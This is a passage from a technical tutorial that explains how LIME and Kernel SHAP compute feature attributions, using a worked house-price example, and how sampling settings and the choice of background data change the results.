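explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
    train, mode="regression", feature_names=names,
    discretize_continuous=False, random_state=0)
```

LIME now draws each value from a single normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation, which are 50 and 28.9 for all three house features. The regression uses standardized values (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For the explained house, these are 0.17 for area, 1.39 for location and −1.04 for age.

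The weight formula is the same, except that the squared distance in standardized units replaces k. The weights can now fall almost to 0. A house with an area of 5, a location score of 10 and an age of 90 has a squared distance of 16.6 from the explained house, so its weight is 0.007, compared with 0.41 when bins are used.

The coefficients are now slopes. Each one gives the change in the predicted price when a feature rises by one standard deviation:

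| Setting | Area | Location | Age | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile bins (default) | +67.7 | +51.0 | +50.0 | 157.8 | 326.4 | 0.14 |
| No bins | +124.1 | +29.9 | −28.9 | 199.4 | 292.4 | 0.99 |
| No bins, sampling around the row | +138.6 | +31.8 | −28.9 | 196.0 | 294.0 | 0.99 |

Age has changed sign, although the model and the house are the same. The +50.0 is the effect of a house being new rather than older, and this house is new. The −28.9 is the effect of making a house 28.9 years older, which is negative for any house. A reader who takes the −28.9 as the contribution of this house's age would wrongly conclude that its age lowers the price. The house is 20 years old, well below the average of 50, so its age raises the price.

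To get a contribution for this house, the user has to multiply each slope by the row's standardized value. The products are +21.5 for area, +41.5 for location and +30.0 for age, and adding them to the intercept gives 292.4. Area has the steepest slope but contributes the least because the house's area is close to average. LIME stores the means and standard deviations in `explainer.scaler.mean_` and `explainer.scaler.scale_`, but `as_list()` returns only the slopes.

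Dividing each slope by its feature's standard deviation gives the effect of one original unit, which is 4.30 for area, 1.04 for location and −1.00 for age. The true values at this house are 4.8, 1.1 and −1. The estimates for area and location are too low because LIME still centers its samples on the average house, and the weights move the effective center only about 37% of the way toward the explained house.

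Three details apply only in this mode:

- Categorical columns still use indicators, so an explanation can list a slope for area beside a coefficient for `heating=gas` that compares gas with the other kinds of heating. The two numbers answer different questions.
- When `num_features` is above 6, LIME selects features by slope times standardized value but sorts the output by slope. A feature whose value equals the training average has a product of 0, so in a model with more features than the limit LIME can drop it however steep its slope.
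- The normal distribution has no limits. About 8% of the sampled values for each house feature fall below 0 or above 100, and 23% of the samples have at least one such value, such as a negative age. The formula returns a price for them anyway. A neural network trained on real houses would return one too, with no data to support it.

The surrogate's R-squared is 0.99 because the house-price formula has no curves or jumps, and its only nonlinear term is a product of two features. The R-squared would be much lower for a tree model with a large jump near the explained row, because a slope fits a jump poorly.

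### Sampling around the explained row

Setting `sample_around_instance=True` centers the normal distributions on the explained row's values instead of the column averages. It works only with `discretize_continuous=False`. Otherwise, LIME ignores it without a warning, so a user who adds it to the default settings gets the same explanation and may wrongly believe it has become more local.

The samples now center on the house's area of 55, location score of 90 and age of 20. The slopes become 138.6, 31.8 and −28.9 per standard deviation. Dividing them by the standard deviation of 28.9 gives 4.8, 1.1 and −1.0, exactly the effects of one more unit of each feature at this house. The surrogate's prediction matches the model's 294. LIME still standardizes the values around the training average, so the contributions become +24.0, +44.0 and +30.0 on top of an intercept of 196.

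This accuracy has a drawback when the explained row is near the edge of the data. When the samples are centered on a location score of 90, about 36% of the sampled scores are above 100, and when they are centered on an age of 20, about 24% of the sampled ages are negative. LIME gives the most weight to the samples closest to the row, and many of these have impossible values for these two features. If the model extrapolates badly, the slope can then reflect its behavior outside the training data more than its behavior on real houses. Sampling around the average has the same problem, but less so for a row like this one.

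The LIME documentation also lists a `sampling_method` argument for `explain_instance`, which can replace the normal draws with Latin hypercube sampling to spread samples more evenly over each feature's range. Some copies of the package lack this argument and raise an error if a user passes it.

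## Running Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP needs a prediction function and background data, the rows from which it takes replacement values for absent features. With a trained model, the calls are:

```python
import shap

explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(model.predict, background)
values = explainer.shap_values(X)     # a plain array
explanation = explainer(X)            # an object for shap's plots
```

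The last two lines do the same calculation, so a user needs only one of them. Release notes on Safety CLI list the direct call as an addition to `KernelExplainer` in the last shap version for Python 3.7, so earlier versions have only `shap_values`. The newest version on SHAP's Python Package Index page is 0.54.1, from October 2026.

Two invented background houses are enough for the house-price model:

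```python
background = np.array([[50.0, 30.0, 60.0],
                       [50.0, 70.0, 40.0]])

explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(house_price, background)
values = explainer.shap_values(row.reshape(1, 3))

explainer.expected_value     # 200.0
values                       # array([[22., 42., 30.]])
```

These two houses give the same averages as the whole range of houses the model covers, so the results are round numbers. A real project would use more rows, often about 100. The next section covers how to choose them.

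The base value (`expected_value` in shap) is the model's average prediction over the background data, here 200. The attributions are +22 for area, +42 for location and +30 for age. Together with the base value, they add up to 294, the price the model predicts for this house.

### The value of a coalition

A coalition is a set of features that keep the explained row's values while the other features take theirs from the background data. Its value is the model's average prediction over the background rows after this replacement:

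v(S) = average over the background rows b of f(features in S from the explained row, the others from b)

For the coalition that contains only area, Kernel SHAP puts the explained house's area of 55 into both background houses and leaves their locations and ages alone:

| Row sent to the model | Area | Location | Age | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First background house, new area | 55 | 30 | 60 | 188 |
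| Second background house, new area | 55 | 70 | 40 | 252 |

The average of 188 and 252 is 220, which is the value of this coalition. A few lines of code do the same for any coalition, where S is a list of column numbers:

```python
def coalition_value(f, x, background, S):
    rows = background.copy()
    rows[:, S] = x[S]
    return f(rows).mean()

coalition_value(house_price, row, background, [0])    # 220.0
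```

Three features make 2³ = 8 coalitions:

| Features from the explained house | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 200 |
| area | 220 |
| location | 240 |
| age | 230 |
| area and location | 264 |
| area and age | 250 |
| location and age | 270 |
| all three | 294 |

The empty coalition's value is the base value, because every feature comes from the background. The full coalition's value is the prediction for the explained house, regardless of the background data.

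Lundberg and Lee instead define a coalition's value as the expected prediction given the known features. If the only known feature of a house were a very large floor area, their definition would average the predictions over the room counts that very large houses tend to have. They then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which leads to the replacement described above. `KernelExplainer` uses this replacement. The features in the house-price example are independent, so both definitions give the same values.

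When features are correlated, the replacement creates unlikely rows, as LIME's sampling does. One advantage of the replacement is that a feature the model never uses always gets an attribution of exactly 0, because changing its value changes no prediction. Under the conditional definition, an unused feature can receive credit because it is correlated with a feature the model does use.

### The Shapley formula

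The coalition values do not immediately give one number per feature. Switching area from its background values to 55 adds 20 to the price if the other features are still at their background values (200 to 220). It adds 24 if location has already switched (240 to 264), because each unit of area is worth more in a good location. The Shapley value averages these increases over all the orders in which the features can switch. With M features, the formula for feature i is

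φᵢ = sum over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For area, the calculation has four terms:

| Already switched | Value before | Value after | Increase | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 200 | 220 | 20 | 1/3 |
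| location | 240 | 264 | 24 | 1/6 |
| age | 230 | 250 | 20 | 1/6 |
| location and age | 270 | 294 | 24 | 1/3 |

Three features have six possible orders. Area comes first in two of them and last in two, so each of these positions has a weight of 1/3. The weighted sum is 20/3 + 24/6 + 20/6 + 24/3 = 22.

Location adds 40 if area has not switched yet and 44 if it has, and these average 42. Age adds 30 in every order, so its Shapley value is 30. The three attributions add up to 94, the difference between this house's price and the base value.

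Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page gives the weight in an equivalent form, 1/M divided by the number of ways to choose |S| features from the other M − 1. This form makes it easier to see that the calculation averages the increases within each coalition size and then averages over the sizes. For area, the averages by size are 20, 22 and 24, and their average is again 22.

These numbers also settle how Kernel SHAP divides the joint term 0.02AQ, which adds 99 to this house's price. The same term adds 50 to the average price, so the attributions have to account for the other 49. The house has 5 more units of area than average and 40 more points for location:

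- Extra area at an average location accounts for 0.02 × 5 × 50 = 5.
- A better location at an average area accounts for 0.02 × 50 × 40 = 40.
- The remaining 0.02 × 5 × 40 = 4 arises only when both features switch.

The Shapley formula splits the last amount, 4, equally. Area therefore gets 5 + 2 = 7 from the joint term and 3 × 5 = 15 from its own term, for a total of 22. Location gets 40 + 2 = 42. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model shows that area should get half of the 4. A reader who sees only the attributions cannot tell that the two features interact.

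### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula by three properties that an additive explanation should have:

- **Local accuracy.** The base value plus all the attributions equals the model's prediction for the explained row.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the row being explained gets an attribution of 0. This matters for inputs such as texts, where a word may not occur. For a complete table row, every feature is present and the property holds automatically.
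- **Consistency.** Suppose that the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. Its attribution must then not fall.

Consistency requires that an explanation method not lower a feature's attribution when the model changes to rely on that feature more. In the house-price model, if a unit of area were worth 3.5 instead of 3 in the second term, every increase in the table above would grow by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the attribution for area would rise from 22 to 24.5.

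Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. Their proof builds on a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young, who derived Shapley values from similar conditions in game theory. An additive method that gives different attributions must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

This uniqueness holds only for a given set of background data. As in the multiplying model of the first section, a different reference gives different attributions, and the theorem does not determine which reference to use.

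Lundberg and Lee also compared Shapley values with people's own judgments in two small puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. In one puzzle, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and share a $5 prize set by the best score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score is 5 with either fever or cough but only 2 with both, and each symptom's Shapley value is 1. The most common answers among the 52 people given the first puzzle and the 30 given the second agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This suggests that many people find the Shapley split fair when they can see the whole game, but it does not show that Shapley values help anyone understand a model with dozens of features.

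### The same numbers from a regression

Kernel SHAP does not apply the Shapley formula directly. It fits the additive form from the first section to the coalition values by weighted least squares, as LIME fits its surrogate to perturbed samples. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem gives the weights that make this regression return Shapley values. A coalition of s features out of M gets the weight

weight(s) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

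where (M choose s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This function is the Shapley kernel. For four features the weights are:

| Features in the coalition | Number of such coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4 |

With four features, Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a coalition that keeps one feature gets the same weight as one that keeps three. LIME's default weights fall as more features change, from 0.80 for a sample that changes one feature to 0.64 for two and 0.51 for three.

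Seldon's page explains the symmetry intuitively: a feature's effect is clearest when the feature is added to an empty coalition or removed from a full one, whereas mid-sized coalitions mix many effects together. With ten features, only 20 of the 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full have size 1 or 9, but they carry 39% of the total weight.

The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, so both get infinite weight and the regression has to match their values exactly. The constant φ₀ must therefore equal the value of the empty coalition, and φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal the prediction. The second condition is called local accuracy. In practice, the software treats both conditions as constraints and uses them to remove two unknowns from the regression.

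With three features, the other six coalitions all have the weight 1/3, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The first constraint sets φ₀ to 200. Write a, q and g for the attributions of area, location and age. The second constraint is a + q + g = 94, so g = 94 − a − q. After subtracting 200 from each coalition value, the errors of the surrogate model are:

| Coalition | Value minus 200 | Fitted | Error |
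|---|---|---|---|
| area | 20 | a | 20 − a |
| location | 40 | q | 40 − q |
| age | 30 | 94 − a − q | a + q − 64 |
| area and location | 64 | a + q | 64 − a − q |
| area and age | 50 | 94 − q | q − 44 |
| location and age | 70 | 94 − a | a − 24 |

The regression minimizes the sum of the squared errors:

(a − 20)² + (a − 24)² + (q − 40)² + (q − 44)² + 2(a + q − 64)²

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at a = 22, halfway between 20 and 24, and the sum of the next two is smallest at q = 42, halfway between 40 and 44. The last term is 0 at these values, so they minimize the whole sum. Age gets 94 − 64 = 30. These are the Shapley values from before.

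The surrogate still differs from the model. It is 2 too high for each of the four coalitions that contain exactly one of area and location, because it adds half of their joint amount when only one of them is present. The constraints force it to match the model only for the empty and full coalitions.

The SHAP notebook *Simple Kernel SHAP* runs the regression for four features in about 30 lines of code. It uses a weight of 10,000 in place of infinity, and its four attributions match those from `KernelExplainer` to eight decimal places. The notebook's model is linear, so the surrogate can fit every coalition exactly and using a finite weight doesn't change the result. For the house-price model, a weight of 10,000 would leave the surrogate about 13 cents short of the predicted price.

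Lundberg and Lee learned while writing their paper that econometricians had already published an equivalent result. *SHAP Computation*, a set of notes on calculating Shapley values, credits it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. The notes leave out the factor M − 1 in the kernel, which does not affect the attributions because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change where the minimum is.

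### Why the weights matter

For any number of features, the constrained regression has an explicit solution. Let Δ be the prediction minus the base value. For each feature i, take all the coalitions that contain it, apart from the full one, and let cᵢ be the weighted sum of their values, each measured from the base value. If c̄ is the average of the c's, then

φᵢ = Δ / M + M / (M − 1) × (cᵢ − c̄)

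The formula gives each feature an equal share of the difference, then raises or lowers that share according to how the coalitions containing the feature compare with the average. For area, c is (20 + 64 + 50) / 3 = 44.67, and the average c over the three features is 50.89, so the formula gives 94/3 + 1.5 × (44.67 − 50.89) = 22.

The factor M / (M − 1) depends on the kernel. In the Shapley kernel, s × (M − s) cancels the number of coalitions of each size that contain one given feature but not another, so every coalition size has the same influence. This matches the recipe of averaging within each size and then over the sizes.

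Other weights break this balance. Suppose a developer kept the two constraints but gave the six middle coalitions LIME's default weights, 0.74 for those with two features and 0.55 for those with one. The attributions would then be about 22.1 for area, 42.1 for location and 29.8 for age, which still add up to 94. But switching age adds exactly 30 in every coalition, with or without the joint term, and the same regression would give age exactly 30 in a model without that term. Age would therefore get different attributions in two models that use it identically, which violates consistency.

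Published software has also used wrong weights. According to ModelOriented's change notes for the R package, `kernelshap()` had a bug in its kernel weight calculation. The developers fixed it and added tests that compare the results with Python's shap. Checking the sum of the SHAP values could not reveal such a bug, because the constraints guarantee that sum.

### Linear models

For a linear model, each feature contributes the same amount in every coalition, so its Shapley value follows the rule from the first section, the coefficient wᵢ times the difference from a reference value. The reference here is the background average x̄ᵢ:

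φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Age enters the house-price model linearly with a coefficient of −1, so it gets −1 × (20 − 50) = +30.

Lundberg and Lee give this formula as a corollary, but they print the model's intercept b as the constant φ₀. The constant should be the average prediction, b + Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ, which equals b only if the sum is 0. The valuation formula from the first section has an intercept of 0, so with the printed constant the explanation of the example house would total only $344,500, leaving out the reference house's value of $889,500. The base value in SHAP's notebook equals the model's intercept, 10, only because the reference row is all zeros.

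### How many coalitions shap uses

The number of coalitions doubles with every additional feature, so enumerating them all soon becomes impractical. The `nsamples` setting of `shap_values` limits how many `KernelExplainer` evaluates. According to the SHAP documentation, the default, `"auto"`, is

nsamples = 2M + 2,048

With M features, the package needs at most 2^M − 2 coalitions, because it already has the values of the empty and full coalitions. For 11 features that is 2,046, and the default limit is 2,070. The default settings therefore cover every coalition for models with up to 11 features, and the regression uses exact coalition values for the background data. With 12 features there are 4,094 coalitions to evaluate, and the default covers about half of them.

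| Features | Possible coalitions | Evaluated by default | Predictions with 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 1,022 | 102,200 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,046 | 204,600 |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 207,200 |
| 15 | 32,766 | 2,078 | 207,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 208,800 |

When the package cannot evaluate every coalition, it starts with the smallest and largest, which have the highest weights, and draws the rest at random, so the attributions vary somewhat from run to run. A later section gives measurements of this variation.

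A user who wants exact values for 12 to 15 features can raise the limit:

```python
M = X.shape[1]
explainer.shap_values(X, nsamples=2**M, l1_reg=False)
```

For 15 features and 100 background rows, this takes about 3.3 million predictions per explained row. The `l1_reg` setting turns off a feature limit that would otherwise apply. A low `nsamples` is enough when the model has few features. For example, SHAP's project page uses `nsamples=100` for a model with four features. Four features have only 14 coalitions to evaluate, so the results are exact.

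In R, *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features. With more features, it combines exact calculations for some coalitions with random sampling of the others.

`KernelExplainer` also leaves out any feature whose value in the explained row equals its value in every background row. Replacing that value with a background value changes nothing, so the feature's attribution is 0, and M in the formulas above counts only the remaining features. If a house and all the background houses have gas heating, the heating column does not add to the computation.

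Kernel SHAP fits all the attributions in one regression, so each coalition provides information about every feature. Lundberg and Lee compared this with the older method of sampling the Shapley formula separately for each feature. They explained predictions of two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

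### What an explanation costs

The documentation describes `nsamples` as the number of times that the package re-evaluates the model, which can mislead. Each coalition requires one prediction per background row, so the cost of explaining one row is

number of predictions ≈ coalitions × background rows

With ten features and 100 background rows, Kernel SHAP makes 102,200 predictions to explain one row. The package also predicts the explained row once, and each background row once when it builds the explainer. LIME makes 5,000 predictions per explanation by default, whatever the size of the training data. At 50,000 predictions a second, Kernel SHAP would need about two seconds for one house and 34 minutes for 1,000 houses. LIME's predictions for 1,000 houses would take 100 seconds.

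Doubling the background rows doubles the number of predictions. Above 11 features, adding more features hardly changes that number, because `nsamples` then grows by only 2 per feature. Accuracy suffers, though, because about 2,000 coalitions have to represent a much larger set of possible coalitions.

`KernelExplainer` can also use a lot of memory, because for each explained row it builds a table with one copy of the background data per coalition and sends it to the model. With 12 features and 10,000 background rows, the table has 20.7 million rows and takes up about 2 gigabytes. Passing a whole training set as background data is a common reason the explainer runs out of memory or appears to hang.

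According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.44.0 gave `KernelExplainer` a faster and more stable solver for its regression, and version 0.47.0 made the explainer faster again. These changes speed up the package's own computation but don't reduce the number of model predictions, so they help little when the model is slow.

RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer* is a version for graphics processors. It has the same default for `nsamples`, but the user sets it when building the explainer instead of when explaining a row. The speedup is largest when the model also runs on the graphics processor. With other models, data transfer time and the model's speed limit the speedup. Seldon's alibi library can instead spread the explained rows over several processor cores.

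Users of some models can avoid Kernel SHAP's long computation. The shap package has separate explainers for tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, and for linear models. According to SHAP, `KernelExplainer` is slower than these because it makes no assumptions about the type of model. Seldon recommends the specialized methods whenever they apply. Kernel SHAP remains useful for other models, and for wrapper functions that combine a model with its preprocessing or convert log prices back to dollars.

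### The ten-feature limit

Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, `shap_values` has set `l1_reg` to `"num_features(10)"` by default. With this setting, the package selects the ten most important features using a lasso-type regression, which can leave features out, and then fits the weighted regression to those ten alone. Every other feature gets an attribution of exactly 0.

The attributions still have to add up to the prediction, so the contributions of the omitted features are added to the attributions of the selected ones. Suppose a model adds up 11 features that contribute 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 to one prediction. These numbers are the correct attributions, and they total 66. By default, shap sets the smallest to 0 and raises each of the others by 0.1, which keeps the total at 66. The distortion grows with the number of features left out. If 20 features contributed 1 each,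 ten would get about 2 and the other ten would get 0.

This happens even if the package has evaluated every coalition. With 11 features, the default settings still discard one, although the coalition values are exact. A zero in the output can therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the default settings discarded it.

The earlier default, `"auto"`, selected features only if the package had evaluated less than 20% of the coalitions, and it used a statistical criterion to choose how many to keep. Under the default `nsamples`, that share is 25% for 13 features and 13% for 14, so models with up to 13 features kept all their attributions. After an upgrade from an older version, a model with 13 features can show three new zero attributions even if the model and data are the same. The API documentation mentions the new default, but the release notes for 0.47.0 do not.

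To keep all the features, the user can turn the selection off or raise the limit:

```python
explainer.shap_values(X, l1_reg=False)
explainer.shap_values(X, l1_reg=f"num_features({X.shape[1]})")
```

The first form appears in Seldon's documentation for alibi, which passes the setting to shap, and `l1_reg=0` has the same effect as that form. The second form uses only options listed in the SHAP documentation. Alibi and RAPIDS still document `"auto"` as their default, so with more than ten features, the same model and background data can produce different attributions in different packages.

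Selecting features further improved the estimates in Lundberg and Lee's experiment, and it suits a model like their second tree, where 97 of the 100 features contribute nothing. House-price models, however, often have many features that each move the price a little, and a limit of ten replaces small true contributions with zeros. When a model has more than ten features, it is safer to set `l1_reg=False` and, if the results vary too much, to raise `nsamples`.

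## Choosing the background data

The background data set the question that Kernel SHAP's attributions answer. With the two background houses in the last section, the question was why this house costs 294 when the average price is 200. A buyer who is also looking at one particular cheaper house would ask something else. Suppose that house has a floor area of 30, a location score of 30 and an age of 70, so the model prices it at 88. It can serve as the only background row:

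```python
cheap = np.array([[30.0, 30.0, 70.0]])

explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(house_price, cheap)
explainer.expected_value                    # 88.0
explainer.shap_values(row.reshape(1, 3))    # array([[105., 51., 50.]])
```

The three attributions now add up to 206, the difference between 294 and 88. Switching area from 30 to 55 adds 90 to the price if location is still at 30 and 120 if location has already been switched to 90, which averages 105. Location adds 36 if area has not yet been switched and 66 if it has, which averages 51. Age adds 50 in every order.

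Area had the smallest attribution before, at +22, and now has the largest, even though the model and the house are the same. Its attribution grew because this house has only 5 more units of area than the average house but 25 more than the cheap one.

### One comparison per background row

Kernel SHAP's result for a large background is an average of such one-to-one comparisons. *EMS Coreset* (2026), which proposes a method for summarizing datasets, uses this fact: the attributions under any background are the weighted average of the attributions against each of its rows alone. The two background houses of the last section show it:

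| Reference house | Its price | Area | Location | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 50, location 30, age 60 | 170 | +21 | +63 | +40 |
| area 50, location 70, age 40 | 230 | +23 | +21 | +20 |
| average of the two | 200 | +22 | +42 | +30 |

Averaging over the background data can hide large differences. Area's attribution would be +198 against a house with an area of 10 and a location score of 50, but −154 against one with an area of 90 and the same location score. Averaged over the full range of houses, these differences nearly cancel, leaving +22. A small attribution can therefore mean either that the model hardly uses the feature or that the explained row is close to the background average.

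### A single house or a subgroup

A single reference row takes the least computation, because each coalition needs only one prediction. A buyer can also follow the explanation, since every amount refers to a difference between two actual houses. But the whole explanation depends on that row, so it has to be a house the reader would accept as a comparison.

A row of zeros rarely qualifies for tabular data. Sarpong and Commey list it among the common references, along with the population mean and samples from the training distribution. For houses, zero means no floor area beyond the minimum, the worst location and a newly built house. The last of these makes the explained house's 20 years count against it:

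| Background | Base value | Area | Location | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all houses | 200 | +22 | +42 | +30 |
| the cheap house | 88 | +105 | +51 | +50 |
| houses with a location score above 75 | 237.5 | +23.9 | +2.6 | +30 |
| a row of zeros | 50 | +214.5 | +49.5 | −20 |

Every row of the table adds up to 294, so local accuracy cannot show which background is appropriate.

The third row uses a subgroup. An owner who already knows that the neighborhood is expensive may want to know why this house costs more than others in good locations. In code, this only requires filtering the data first:

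```python
good = train[train[:, 1] > 75]
background = shap.sample(good, 100, random_state=0)
```

Location's attribution falls from +42 to +2.6 because the comparison houses share the good location. The effect of the expensive neighborhood is now included in the base value, which rises from 200 to 237.5. A reader who sees only the attributions could conclude that location hardly affects the model's predictions, so an explanation with a subgroup background should name the subgroup and show the base value. A subgroup also has fewer rows to draw from, so if only 30 houses qualify, the explanation is based on just those 30.

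### The whole training set or a random sample

The whole training set is the natural background for explaining why a prediction differs from the average. The SHAP documentation recommends it for small problems, but using it for larger ones requires too much computation. With ten features and 10,000 background rows, one explanation takes 10.2 million predictions.

The usual substitute is a random sample, which `shap.sample` draws. The recommended size for the R package *kernelshap* is 50 to 500 rows. If the user supplies no background, the package draws 200 of the rows to be explained, provided there are enough. If those rows are all luxury houses, the background will be too, and each prediction will be explained relative to luxury houses, even though the user did not choose that comparison. The package also accepts a weight for each background row, which helps if the data contain too many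 houses of one kind.

Drawing the background data at random introduces an error that is easy to calculate for the house-price model. Area's attribution depends mainly on the average area of the background houses, and changes by 4.4 for each unit of error in that average. With 100 randomly drawn houses, the average is typically off by 2.9, so area's attribution is typically off by about 12.7, more than half its correct value of 22. The typical errors for location and age are only about 3. In roughly 27% of such samples, area's attribution would wrongly exceed age's. With 1,600 houses, the typical error for area falls to about 3.2, and this happens in fewer than 1% of samples.

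The base value and the attributions still add up to 294 in every sample, because their errors cancel. If the sampled houses happen to be small, the base value is too low and the attribution for area is too high.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the same effect on real data. One of their tests used a neural network that predicts credit delinquency from ten features. They drew five random backgrounds, explained 9,000 people's predictions with each, and compared the results in pairs. The three most important features differed in 49% of the comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600 rows. They evaluated every coalition for this dataset, so the differences came from the background rows.

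The attributions changed very little in absolute terms, but many features had attributions of similar size, so small shifts changed their ranking. On a diabetes dataset with only 313 training rows, Hwang and colleagues could use every row as background, and the disagreement fell to about zero. All of their models were classifiers, but the mechanism is the same for a regression model.

*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a regression study of a cement alternative made from slag, reports more reassuring results. It tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows on ten random splits of the data, and the feature rankings and average attribution sizes hardly changed. However, these results are based on absolute attributions averaged over a whole test set. If a sample of small houses adds 10 to area's attribution for every house, positive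 attributions grow and negative ones move closer to zero, so the average absolute size can stay almost the same while each single explanation is wrong by 10. A stable global ranking is therefore not enough to justify a background size for explaining one prediction.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found, with one dataset and one deep-learning model, that larger backgrounds give more stable attributions. It recommends timing a pilot run with about 100 rows to work out how many rows the available computing time allows, then using that many.

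Better sampling can reduce the number of rows needed. Random sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) replaces random selection with kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small set of actual rows whose joint distribution resembles that of the full data. Kernel thinning reduced Kernel SHAP's error by 38–40% on four datasets, with error measured against explanations that used the full validation data as background. Across the paper's wider tests, random sampling needed two to three times as many rows to match it. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second with the Python package goodpoints.

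The background sample can also be manipulated. Baniecki and colleagues cite a published attack that distorts attributions by biasing the choice of background rows, and warn that an analyst could try random seeds until the explanation looks right. Fixing the seed before looking at any explanation, and reporting it, makes this harder.

### Summaries with shap.kmeans

The shap package can also replace the data with a small number of representative rows:

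```python
background = shap.kmeans(train, 25)
```

When the whole training set is too large to use as background data, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data with SHAP's k-means function. The function divides the rows into groups of similar ones and represents each group by its average. It weights each average in proportion to the number of rows in its group, and rounds each of the average's values to the nearest one that occurs in that column.

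Clustering keeps each column's weighted average the same as its average in the full data, apart from rounding. A linear model's attributions depend only on these averages, so even one cluster would give the right attributions. For the house-price model, clustering almost eliminates the sampling error in area's attribution.

Curved models are different, because the average of a curve is not the curve at the average. Take the model f = x², with x spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average of x is 50, so a single mean row gives a base value of 2,500. The average of x² over the full data is about 3,333. The gap of 833 is the variance of x, which a single row cannot represent. It can even reverse the sign of an attribution, as in this explanation of x = 55, where the model predicts 3,025:

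| Background | Base value | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| one mean row | 2,500 | +525 |
| five equal clusters | 3,300 | −275 |
| ten equal clusters | 3,325 | −300 |
| full data | 3,333 | −308 |

An x value of 55 is above average, but the model's prediction for it is below the average prediction. With only the mean row as background, Kernel SHAP gives this value a positive contribution.

A few clusters remove most of the error in this example because they cover a single feature well. With 10 or 20 features, 100 clusters are spread much more thinly, and each average can be far from the rows it represents. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations that used 100 background rows with explanations that used the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed in 89% of the comparisons when the background came from k-means, but in only 6% when it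 was a random sample. Yet k-means gave almost the same result on every run, so an analyst who checked only repeatability would have preferred it. Hwang and colleagues describe the k-means result as the answer to a slightly different question, since the compressed background defines its own Shapley values.

K-means summaries also handle categorical columns poorly. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of houses with electric heating (code 0) and oil heating (code 2). The average code is 1, which means gas, and rounding to an observed value does not help because gas is a valid code. For this reason, Seldon's alibi library uses k-means summaries only when the data have no categorical or grouped columns, and otherwise samples at random.

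For a smooth model with a few numerical features, `shap.kmeans` is a reasonable way to save time. For tree ensembles, categorical columns or many features, a random sample of several hundred rows is safer. Either way, the user can compare the explainer's `expected_value` with the model's average prediction over the whole training set, which takes one prediction per row. A large difference shows that the background is unrepresentative, but a small one does not prove that the individual attributions are right.

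### What LIME takes from its training data

Unlike Kernel SHAP with its background data, LIME never sends the rows of its `training_data` to the model. It uses them to compute the bins, frequencies, means and spreads from which it generates samples. According to LIME's documentation, a user can supply these statistics directly through `training_data_stats`, which may help when the original rows are confidential. The statistics do not show how the columns vary together.

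LIME has no base value either, but its coefficients for numerical columns compare the explained row's bin with the other bins, so the training data still affect the comparison. If a user passes only houses with an area of up to 50, the top bin starts at 37.5 and includes the explained house, whose area is 55. The area coefficient rises from +67.7 to about +101.5. Apart from the explained row, LIME then queries the model only at areas up to 50. A subgroup that is a sensible background for Kernel SHAP can be a poor choice for LIME if it excludes values like those of the explained row.

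### Features that move together

Every background option so far combines values from different houses. Kernel SHAP takes the features in the coalition from the explained house and all the others from one background house, so values from the same house still fit together. LIME samples each column separately, so its sampled values need not fit together. When features are strongly correlated, both methods therefore query the model about houses that could not exist.

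An extreme case shows what this does to the attributions. Suppose that a model predicts

price = 4 × x₁

where x₁ is the floor area according to the builder. The data also contain x₂, the floor area according to the tax office, which is always equal to x₁. The model ignores x₂. The average area is 50, so the average price is 200, and the house to explain has an area of 80 and a price of 320. The two columns have to share a difference of 120.

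`KernelExplainer` uses independent replacement, so for the coalition that contains only x₂, x₁ comes from the background and the value stays at 200. Conditional replacement, Lundberg and Lee's original definition, instead averages the predictions over houses that share the known values. If x₂ is known to be 80, x₁ must also be 80, and the coalition's value is 320.

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
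|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 200 |
| x₁ | 320 | 320 |
| x₂ | 200 | 320 |
| both | 320 | 320 |
| Attribution of x₁ | +120 | +60 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | +60 |

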